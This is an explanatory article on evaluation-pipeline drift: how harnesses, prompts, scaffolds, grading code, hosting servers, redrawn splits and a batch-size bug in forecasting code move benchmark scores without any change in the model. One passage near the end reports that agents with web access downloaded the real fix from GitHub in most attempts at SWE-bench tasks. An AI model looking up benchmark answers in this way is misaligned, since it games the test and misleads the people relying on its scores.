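# Evaluation-pipeline drift and apparent progress on machine-learning leaderboards

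## How can a leaderboard score rise when the model is no better?

Evaluation-pipeline drift is an unintended or unreported change in how people test machine-learning models that occurs between two scores someone later compares. It matters because the field tracks its progress largely through such comparisons. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as science questions with an answer key or bugs in real software with tests that a repair must pass. Its builders often divide the items into a training set, from which a model may learn, a validation set, on which developers tune their choices, and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. This division is called the split. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their test scores, and when a new entry takes first place, people usually conclude that someone has built a better model.

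A higher score shows that the model is better only if the rest of the evaluation pipeline stayed the same. That pipeline includes the test items, the prompts, the code that runs the model, the code that grades it, and the metric, which is the formula that turns graded outputs into a score. Much of it is in the harness, the software that feeds a benchmark's items to a model, collects the outputs and grades them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, describe the benchmark as the "what" of evaluation and the harness as the "how". They note that a bug in a harness can show up as a slightly different score, whereas a bug in ordinary software tends to cause a crash or a failed test. Of the 57 harnesses they studied, 8.8% had any feature to warn users when a score dropped between runs.

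### One question on its way to a score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a modern benchmark gets. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes how a question from this set becomes part of a score.

The question and its four options are the same everywhere, but the text around them varies, as does the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words). One popular harness, from the research group EleutherAI, ends its template with an instruction to think step by step and uses a default temperature of 0 for models reached over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals code requires a last line in a fixed format and sets the temperature to 0.5. The code OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models drops the step-by-step instruction and sets the temperature to 1.0.

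The prompt then goes to a server that hosts the model. Many competing hosts serve models with public weights, and Epoch AI found that some cut answers off below the advertised length limit and others returned errors under load. One host never received the correct setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at three different effort levels. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count a failed request as a wrong answer or try it again. Next, a short program searches the reply for a letter from A to D, usually by pattern matching, and a correct answer gets no credit if the programmer did not foresee its form. Finally, the evaluator averages the scores over questions, and often over 8 to 32 repeated runs.

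Most of these choices usually have little effect on scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the averages ran from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much, and developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond agree with independent ones. Occasionally, though, the effect is large. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one whose code stopped the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 outputs its reasoning before its answer, so it hit a line break early and returned nothing. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before grading, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. People would soon realise that a failure this large came from the pipeline and not the model. A similar fault that spoils one answer in fifty is harder to notice. It lowers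 scores by two points, and once someone repairs it, every model tested afterwards looks two points better.

The pipeline involves more choices when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. It then includes a scaffold, the software that turns the model into an agent, with its prompts, tools and control loop. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real problem reports from Python software projects; the model edits the code, and automated tests decide whether the edit works. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Tools can matter even more in calculation-heavy fields. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a study of engineering benchmarks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% on a materials-science test with its tools and 38% without them.

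### Splitting a gain into its parts

Berriche and colleagues write the score of model m on benchmark b as a chain of functions, S_b(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). D is the dataset, P turns its items into prompts, I runs the model on them, E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades. For a comparison of two leaderboard entries it is enough to bundle everything except the model into a single variable p, the pipeline, and write the score as S(m, p). Call the old and new models m₀ and m₁, and the old and new pipelines p₀ and p₁. An invented example gives all four combinations:

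| | Old pipeline, p₀ | New pipeline, p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, m₀ | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| New model, m₁ | 71.5 | 74.0 |

A leaderboard normally shows two of these numbers, the 70.0 from last year and the 74.0 from this week, and readers see a gain of 4.0 points. That headline gain is the sum of three terms:

- the model's gain under the old pipeline, S(m₁, p₀) − S(m₀, p₀) = 71.5 − 70.0 = 1.5
- the pipeline's effect on the old model, S(m₀, p₁) − S(m₀, p₀) = 73.0 − 70.0 = 3.0
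- the interaction, [S(m₁, p₁) − S(m₀, p₁)] − [S(m₁, p₀) − S(m₀, p₀)] = 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5

So the old model would also have gained three quarters of the apparent progress if someone had retested it under the new pipeline. The interaction measures how much the new model's lead depends on the pipeline. It might be negative because the new grading code forgives untidy answers and the old model gave more of them. The new model leads by 1.5 points under the old pipeline and 1.0 under the new. Both figures are correct, and arithmetic can't determine which to use. A bridging run, in which someone runs the same model under both pipelines, would supply the old model's missing score of 73.0 under the new pipeline. That is enough to divide the 4.0-point rise into 3.0 points from the pipeline and 1.0 from the model as currently measured, but isolating the interaction also requires the new model's score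 under the old pipeline.

Pipeline effects of this sort occur on real leaderboards. The changelog on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the scaffold, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. When Epoch AI reran key models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new set-up a version number and removed the older results from its default graph, so this was not drift in the sense used here. Had it made the same upgrade without announcing it, the graph would have shown a jump even though the models had not improved. Not all leaderboards separate results this way. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that a model submitted in February and one submitted in July may have been graded by different code, even though their scores appear in the same column.

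The model and the scaffold can also interact, which can change how models rank. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the variation in agents' scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness (chiefly the scaffold), and an interaction between the two. Among the public results they collect, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. Six leading models score within 4.9 points of one another under the standard scaffold. On the same benchmark, adding one search tool to an otherwise identical set-up reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that papers usually claim advances of 2 to 4 points for a new model.

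They conclude that, among comparable models on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model does. The leaderboard figures are weak support for such a broad claim, because they compare one model's range with the spread across six models. One could also fairly object to treating the scaffold as part of the measuring instrument, since people who buy a coding agent get the scaffold along with the model, and for them the 9.5-point difference is real. But a leaderboard that lists only model names wrongly credits the model when a better scaffold improves the agent.

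A bigger test set does not remove these errors. Each S(m, p) includes some random variation, which more items and more runs reduce. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and agent software on medical tasks, reports the variation between repeated runs separately from the model, harness and interaction effects. But as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out, more items and runs do not reduce the error from choices the evaluator fixed for the whole test, such as the scoring method. To learn how much such a choice contributed, an evaluator has to vary it. Even a leaderboard with a hundred thousand items can therefore show a precise score change that comes from drift in the pipeline.

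How hard it is to measure the pipeline term depends on which step changed. If only the extraction or grading differs, an evaluator can run the new code on saved outputs, which, as Berriche and colleagues note, isolates the effect exactly. A new prompt or length limit requires new outputs from the model, which add random variation to the measurement.

### Why drift that favours nobody still inflates published gains

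Pipeline changes would inflate published gains even if their average effect over many comparisons were zero. Some changes help the new model and some hurt it, but people publish the comparisons that look like gains.

Suppose a series of new models are exactly as good as the old ones, but pipeline differences shift each comparison by a random amount, following a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers publish only when the apparent gain exceeds 1 point, about a quarter of the comparisons pass, and their average gain is about 1.9 points, all of it spurious. The inflation shrinks as the true gain grows. With a true gain of 1 point, half the comparisons pass and the published average is 2.2; with a true gain of 3, about nine in ten pass and the average is 3.3.

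*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, offers a rough check on the guess of 1.5 points for the spread. It scored other groups' models in its own harness and compared the results with those groups' published scores for the same models. Over 18 evaluations, the median absolute difference was about 2 points, and two differences were about 13. If ordinary differences follow a bell curve, a median of 2 implies a standard deviation near 3, twice the figure in the example. At that spread, more than a third of the worthless comparisons would pass, with an average apparent gain of 3.1 points. Harnesses from separate laboratories probably differ more than successive versions of one harness do, so 3 may be too high for a well-kept leaderboard.

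The same check gives some reason to doubt that drift is neutral. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, all four of the outside models scored lower in the common harness than in their developers' own reports. Four models are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern we would expect if developers settle on the set-up that suits their model.

Selection favors other kinds of luck in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines luck in which tasks a test includes. The top model on a crowded leaderboard is probably good but probably also lucky. For the two models tied at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the paper estimates that luck added 0.9 points to each score. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. The method treats the scaffold as part of each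 entry, so its correction does not remove the scaffold's contribution to the score.

### Contamination, selective reporting and silent model updates

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sorts 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 into 22 recurring concerns about how researchers evaluate models. Several of these can raise a score without any drift, and they need different remedies.

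Contamination means that a model's training data included test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes prompting three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recall the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Because contamination is a change in the model, its effect is part of the model's own gain in the decomposition, and rerunning both models under one pipeline will not remove it.

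Selective reporting means testing many versions and publishing the best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, and argued that picking the best of so many inflates the winner's rating. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, still allows many private variants but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after its release. New votes are a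 good remedy for Arena, but a benchmark with a fixed test set has no equivalent, because a lucky score on the same items never changes. Publishing every attempt would reveal the selection but would not remove any differences between evaluation pipelines.

Sometimes a provider changes the model but keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of deepseek-chat in *Silent Updates*. DeepSeek's customers have been able to call that name since May 2024, and the company has used it for several versions of the underlying model. Two scores under the name can therefore both be correct but describe different models. Only two of the nine providers they examined publish a central list of which dated version each such name currently points to.

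Outside users sometimes cannot tell a silent model update from pipeline drift. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a tiny prompt to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 likely changes across 29 of the models. The test responds both to new weights, which change the model, and to new serving software or hardware, which changes the pipeline, and it is not designed to distinguish between them.

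## What happens when the test data change under the same benchmark name?

A benchmark usually keeps its name when its test data change, so two scores under that name may come from different sets of items. Someone may redraw the split, which puts different items in the test set. A setting in the evaluation code may silently drop some items, or some items may fail to run and the evaluator averages over the rest. When benchmark owners revise a task openly, readers can tell from the version number which test a score belongs to.

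### How the batch size changed the test set in forecasting

A well-documented case comes from time-series forecasting, where a model predicts future measurements from past ones. Many papers use ETT, a group of four datasets with load and oil-temperature readings from electricity transformers. Two of them, ETTh1 and ETTh2, have hourly readings and a standard test period of 2,880 hours. For each test window, the model receives the readings up to a certain hour and predicts, say, the next 96. The evaluator then moves the window forward by one hour and repeats. The last window has to end within the test period, so a forecast horizon of 96 hours gives 2,880 − 96 + 1 = 2,785 windows. The usual metric is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values, so lower is better.

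Graphics processors handle windows in groups called batches. If the batch size doesn't divide the number of windows evenly, the last batch is incomplete, and a setting in the data-loading code determines whether to process or discard it. Discarding it does little harm in training, because the data are reshuffled and used again. But the code released with Informer, a 2021 forecasting model, also discarded the last incomplete batch of test windows, and many later projects reused that code.

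The number of lost windows is the remainder when the total is divided by the batch size. With 2,785 windows, a batch size of 32 makes 87 full batches and drops 1 window. A batch size of 512 makes 5 full batches and drops 225 windows, which is 8% of the test set. Researchers often choose the batch size to suit their hardware, so a graphics card's memory could affect which windows counted towards a published score.

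This would matter little if the lost windows were typical. But the code reads the test windows in time order, so it always dropped the latest ones. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, a forecasting benchmark, measured the effect for three models on ETTh2. They used a horizon of 336 hours, which gives 2,545 windows:

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
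| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

All three models look better as the batch size grows, because the end of this test period is unusually hard to predict. PatchTST's error averages 0.420 over all the windows and 0.375 without the last 113. If the same trained model produced both figures, those 113 windows must average about 1.4, nearly four times as much as the rest.

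The models don't benefit equally. Between the top and bottom rows, the error falls by 17% for PatchTST, 13% for DLinear and 9% for FEDformer. FEDformer has the lowest error on the full test set, but PatchTST has the lowest at batch sizes of 64 and above. Comparisons between papers can be even more misleading. Suppose a researcher tested PatchTST at a batch size of 512 and copied FEDformer's score from a paper that had used a batch size of 1. PatchTST's error would appear to be about 15% lower, when on the full test set it is 2% higher. Qiu and colleagues object to discarding the last batch unless every method does the same. But even if every method used the same batch size, this would leave some of the hardest windows out of the test.

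### Correcting the published tables

Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023) introduced FITS, a forecasting model with about 10,000 parameters. In a later version of the paper, they reported fixing a "long-standing bug" in the shared code, and they reran the competing models as well as their own.

The correction came in the middle of a race to build ever smaller models. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseTSF*, presented a model with fewer than 1,000 parameters. The main table of their paper takes its competitors' scores from the first version of the FITS paper, which predates the fix, and an appendix gives corrected results. These are the errors on ETTh2:

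| Horizon (hours) | SparseTSF, before | FITS, before | SparseTSF, after | FITS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.267 | 0.274 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| 192 | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| 336 | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| 720 | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.383 | 0.378 |

SparseTSF had the lowest error in the table at all four horizons before the fix, but FITS is ahead at all four after it. SparseTSF's error rose by 4% to 15%. Lin and colleagues used a batch size of 256 on small datasets. If they also tested at that size, they lost 8% of the windows at a horizon of 96 hours and 9% at 336, compared with about 5% at the other two. The horizons that lost the most windows also had the largest increases in error, as expected if the bug was the main cause.

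The other models' before-and-after differences are harder to attribute to the fix alone. Lin and colleagues reran FITS with new settings. DLinear's error at 96 hours fell from 0.338 to 0.282 after the fix. Putting difficult windows back into the test is unlikely to have lowered the error, so something else probably changed as well. *TFB* is better evidence of the bug's effect, while the SparseTSF tables are more useful for showing how it could change a published ranking.

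Lin and colleagues print both the original and the corrected results, so readers can check their conclusion that the two agree. That conclusion is fair for three of their four datasets. SparseTSF still comes first at every horizon on ETTh1, and its errors on the larger Electricity and Traffic datasets rose by at most 0.01. But the paper also says that SparseTSF ranks in the top two in every test, and after the fix it is fourth on ETTh2 at 96 hours and third at 192. The model's small size is impressive with either set of results.

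### Why the bug outlived its discovery

Most, but not all, of the public code had the fix by 2026. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada checked the test code of 16 forecasting projects in September 2026 (*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*). Nine process the last batch. A tenth discards incomplete batches but tests one window at a time, so it loses nothing. Another still has the bug but dates from before anyone reported it. The other five drop windows by default, and developers had updated three of these in 2025 or 2026.

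One of the five, xPatch, does so on purpose. According to its documentation, the default setting keeps the "drop-last trick" to match published baselines, and separate results without the trick are linked. This choice is understandable, because if the scores in other papers leave out the hardest windows, a team that restores them only for its own model will make that model look worse than it should. Rerunning the older models avoids the problem but takes more work than copying their published scores.

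Researchers also keep using old results after the code is fixed. Ait Yahia and colleagues used published results for two models to show how forecasts change with input length. The CycleNet results come from corrected code, but the SparseTSF results predate the fix, so the researchers printed the two sets in separate blocks and warned readers not to compare them.

A benchmark can also define its test windows so that they don't depend on the batch size. *It's TIME* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, uses windows that don't overlap and sets their number by dividing the length of the test period by the horizon and rounding down. For a test period of 2,880 hours and a horizon of 336, this would give eight windows and leave the last 192 hours unused for every model.

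### Redrawn splits

Papers that use the ETT datasets don't all split them the same way. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe the standard split as the first 20 months of data, with 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing (60/20/20 in percentages). *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses 70/10/20 on the same datasets.

The effect depends on whether the percentages apply to the same 20 months or to the whole hourly series of 17,420 readings. In the first case, the test set would stay the same and the model would get two more months of training data. In the second, the test set would be the last 3,484 hours, only 464 of which are in the standard test set. A results table headed "ETTh1" doesn't show which split was used.

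Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, depart further from the standard. They study models that keep adjusting while in use, so they wanted a long test period and chose a "deliberately nonstandard" split of 25/5/70. In their ETTh2 experiments, DLinear without any adjustment has an error of 1.29 when it forecasts one day ahead. In Lin and colleagues' corrected table, its error is 0.28 when it forecasts four days ahead, which ought to be harder. The split is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the two groups also trained DLinear differently. Fentazi and colleagues test all their methods on the same data, so their own comparisons are sound. But anyone who compared the two figures directly would conclude that forecasting had become much worse.

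A new split can also change how closely the test items resemble the training items. Gurov (2026) measured this directly in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, which follows lines of code in 120 software projects. Its models predict how soon a line will disappear, using only facts known when a programmer first added it. In the comparison of splits, a line counts as removed if it disappears along with its file or in a large deletion. The models are scored by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

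An early classifier did so well that Gurov didn't believe the result. Gurov then kept the model and the lines fixed and changed only how the lines were split into training and test sets. Concordance was 0.83 when all lines from one file stayed on the same side of the split, about 0.75 when all lines from one commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together) did, and 0.72 when the model trained on older lines and predicted the fate of newer ones. For pairs from the same project, concordance fell similarly, from 0.71 with the file split to 0.61 with the time split.

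The file split suffers from leakage, which means that information about the test items reaches the model before or during the test, even though none of the model's inputs came from the future. One commit often adds lines to several files, and lines added together tend to survive or disappear together. Of those that later disappear, about two thirds are removed in a single commit. A file split puts some of these lines in the training set and others in the test set, so the model is trained on the outcomes of lines that were added with the test lines. The same problem occurs in chemistry when similar molecules appear in both the training and test sets.

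Gurov also considered whether the leak came from lines that were deleted together. Keeping such lines on the same side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77, and the commit split, which ignores deletions, lowered it further. Gurov concludes that shared origin matters more than shared deletion. This seems likely, but the two explanations are hard to separate because lines added together are so often deleted together.

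Gurov repeated the forward-in-time test for five periods, and concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. The highest figure, 0.72, is for the half-year used in the other splits. The choice of test period can therefore move the score by 0.17, more than the 0.11 gap between the file split and the forward test. A benchmark whose rules require testing on later data but don't fix the dates could still drift a long way. Random splits are useful for checking whether a ranking depends on one particular division of the data, but here every random draw of files would have reproduced the leak.

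### Items that fail to run

Software benchmarks have a further problem because each task needs a working copy of a real project, with the right versions of its dependencies. OpenAI has reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, excluding the 23 that did not run on its own systems.

Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477 tasks, for a score of 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 334/500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 357/500, or 71.4%. In general, with k successes on n completed tasks out of N, the full score lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N. The width of that range equals the share of missing tasks, which here is 4.6 points. During 2025, the top score on this benchmark typically rose by 0.8 points at a time.

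The range extends further below the reported score than above it, and this imbalance grows as models improve. At 70.0%, the missing tasks could lower the score by 3.2 points or raise it by 1.4. At 90%, they could lower it by 4.1 points or raise it by 0.5. The bounds don't show which value is most likely. If the 23 tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, a model scoring 70% would probably have solved about 16 of them and kept roughly the same score. But large, complicated projects may be harder to set up and harder to repair, in which case the reported score is too high.

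Sometimes an item is missing because of the model being tested. Fentazi and colleagues left one method out of their tests on the Traffic dataset because it was prohibitively slow on the dataset's 862 series. An average over the remaining datasets would not penalize the method for being slow. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, deals with gaps in a 21-dataset forecasting benchmark by excluding three datasets, which leaves 14 models on 18 datasets. All the models are then compared on the same datasets, but a model is not penalized for the settings it cannot handle.

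Omitting an unusual item can change an average a great deal. Forecasting papers normally average the error over four horizons, the longest being 720 steps. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* omits the 720-step horizon for Exchange, a dataset of daily exchange rates, because the test period is too short for its protocol. When Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to Exchange, its error was 0.084 at 96 steps and 0.916 at 720. The same forecasts would therefore have a much lower average error over the three shorter horizons than over all four.

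When developers publish which tasks their models solved, others can compare two models on the tasks that both attempted without running anything again. For example, a hypothetical rival to the model above might run all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and solve 345, for a score of 69.0%, a point lower. If 10 of its successes were among the 23 tasks that the first model never attempted, it solved 335 of the 477 shared tasks, one more than the first model.

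## How far can the evaluation code alone move a score?

Scores can also change when every test item stays the same. The code that presents the questions and processes the answers usually moves a score by a few points, but sometimes it determines which model ranks first. The best-known case involved MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

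### Three ways to read a multiple-choice answer

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked AI models with public weights, noticed that LLaMA-65B, Meta's largest LLaMA model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted a program by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, while the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran both programs, and a third from Stanford's HELM project (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), on the same eight models.

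All three programs put five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether a line named the subject, but they differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The Berkeley program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. HELM had the model generate its answer and gave credit only for the right letter. The January 2023 version of the harness calculated the probability of each full answer (the letter and the text after it) by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens.

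Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10, C 0.08, D 0.05 and the word "The" 0.40. The Berkeley program ignores "The", picks A and marks the question correct. In HELM the model writes "The" and gets no credit. In the harness the length of the answers matters. If the texts of A, B and C each add eight tokens after the letter and the text of D adds three, and each added token has a probability of 0.5, then A gets 0.30 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.001, and D gets 0.05 × 0.5³, or about 0.006, so the harness picks D. An evaluator can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would put A first again.

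These are some of the scores Hugging Face obtained:

| Model | Berkeley: most probable letter | HELM: written letter | Harness: most probable whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7.8 points in the Berkeley program and by 6.6 in HELM, but lost by 3.9 in the harness. The harness raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score by 7 points, from close to guessing, so it wasn't simply stricter. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models was 38 points in the Berkeley program and 19 in the harness. The prompts probably explain little of this, since the Berkeley and HELM programs also used different prompts and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points.

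A bug probably caused part of the gap. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, a user blamed the way the harness split the prompt and the answer into tokens, which seemed to affect only LLaMA models. That would help explain why the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only 3. Contributors then changed the harness to work like the Berkeley program, which raised LLaMA-65B's score to 63.7%. Hugging Face reran the models on its leaderboard with the new code. If it had used the new code only for new entries, a new model that scored 60% would have seemed 11 points better than LLaMA-65B when it was almost 4 points worse.

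Two scores may not be comparable even if they were produced by the same general method. A user in the same thread mentioned another program that, like HELM, had the models write their answers. It gave LLaMA-65B about 63%, in line with HELM, but gave Falcon-40B only 49%, 8 points below HELM's score. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) later tested such details systematically. Changes as small as reordering the options or selecting the answer by another method moved models by up to 8 places in rankings on tests like MMLU.

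### Developers' scores against a standard prompt

Developers also chose their own prompts, and sometimes used different methods for the two sides of a comparison. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra had reasoned step by step before answering, but GPT-4 was given only the usual five examples. With five examples and no reasoning, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

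In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested 25 models on all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five examples for each subject, and published every prompt and answer. Their scores differed from those the developers had reported by a median of 1.2 points and a maximum of 5.0, enough to change some rankings. Anthropic had reported 78.5% for Claude 2.1, slightly above the 77.6% that Mistral reported for Mixtral 8x22B. In HELM, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% and Mixtral 8x22B scored 77.8%.

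All eight models available only through a company's servers scored lower in HELM than in their developers' reports, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 models with public weights scored an average of 0.5 points higher in HELM. Developers of closed models may have chosen more flattering prompts, which outsiders could not easily check, and some had tested versions that they never released.

But the standard prompt may also have suited some models better than others. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's own format. Using the same evaluation code for every model removes differences in procedure, but it can still underrate a model that would score higher with a different prompt.

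### Prompts and answer extraction in current tests

Prompt wording seems to matter less for current reasoning models on simple tests. The 6-point range that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond is about 12 questions, and the differences between prompts and temperatures were not statistically significant. Epoch AI's comparison could have missed a real effect of 2 or 3 points, but it rules out one close to the 15 points that LLaMA-65B lost in 2023, at least for this model.

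Other tests are more sensitive to the evaluation setup. The engineering study *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced MMLU and three science benchmarks and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Whether a prompt raised or lowered accuracy depended on the type of task, so an evaluator cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Removing o4-mini's tools had a much larger effect than changing the prompt.

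In Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, different programs for extracting the answer produced different scores for eight of the ten models, with a median difference of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. The choice between reading probabilities and reading written answers, which also separated the MMLU programs, changed the scores of eight models by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. These median differences are about as large as the gains often celebrated on leaderboards. The largest differences usually mean that something has broken.

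When Berriche and colleagues standardised the whole pipeline, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each model had eight chances to move that far, and a small change in score can shift a model several places when scores are close.

### Scaffolds compared with reruns

Agents have more ways to succeed or fail, and early evidence suggested that the scaffold could matter as much as the model. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives several examples. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 23% in one public scaffold and 33.2% in another. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Brand and Denain observed that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, and that each such error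 made them fail the task. A low score may therefore mean only that a model is not used to a particular set of commands.

Epoch AI's later figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite a single-model swing of nearly 48 points on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But these are the most striking cases, and most such comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Repeating a run with nothing changed also gives a different score. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

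Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between plain reruns. They tested seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code and OpenCode, which are full products, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the remaining tasks.

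No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed the same median share. Liu and Han could score 445 tasks in the larger set, enough to limit how large any small effect could be. On those tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds running the same model were within 5 points, even after allowing for chance. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

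They also found two large exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Many of the model's replies hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs. It solved 27 of the 45 tasks both times, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, OpenCode led by only 1.8 points.

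This is the best evidence so far that scaffolds usually matter less than the headline examples suggest, at least on this benchmark. It doesn't rule out large effects on other benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 4.5's gain from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro. Poor connections between scaffolds and benchmarks may explain some of the earlier gaps. Liu and Han cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

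Network access was a more serious problem than the choice of scaffold. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access to everything except the model. A benchmark could list the same tasks, model and scaffold for runs with and without web access, even though agents with access could look up the answers.

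### The company that hosts the model

An evaluator can fix the prompt and scaffold but often has less control over the servers that run the model. To measure how the choice of host affects scores, Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several models with public weights through competing hosts, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between hosts. Besides the faults in length limits and reasoning settings, some hosts returned empty replies or refused requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI tried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score on its own leaderboard, so the experiment shows what a less careful evaluator might report.

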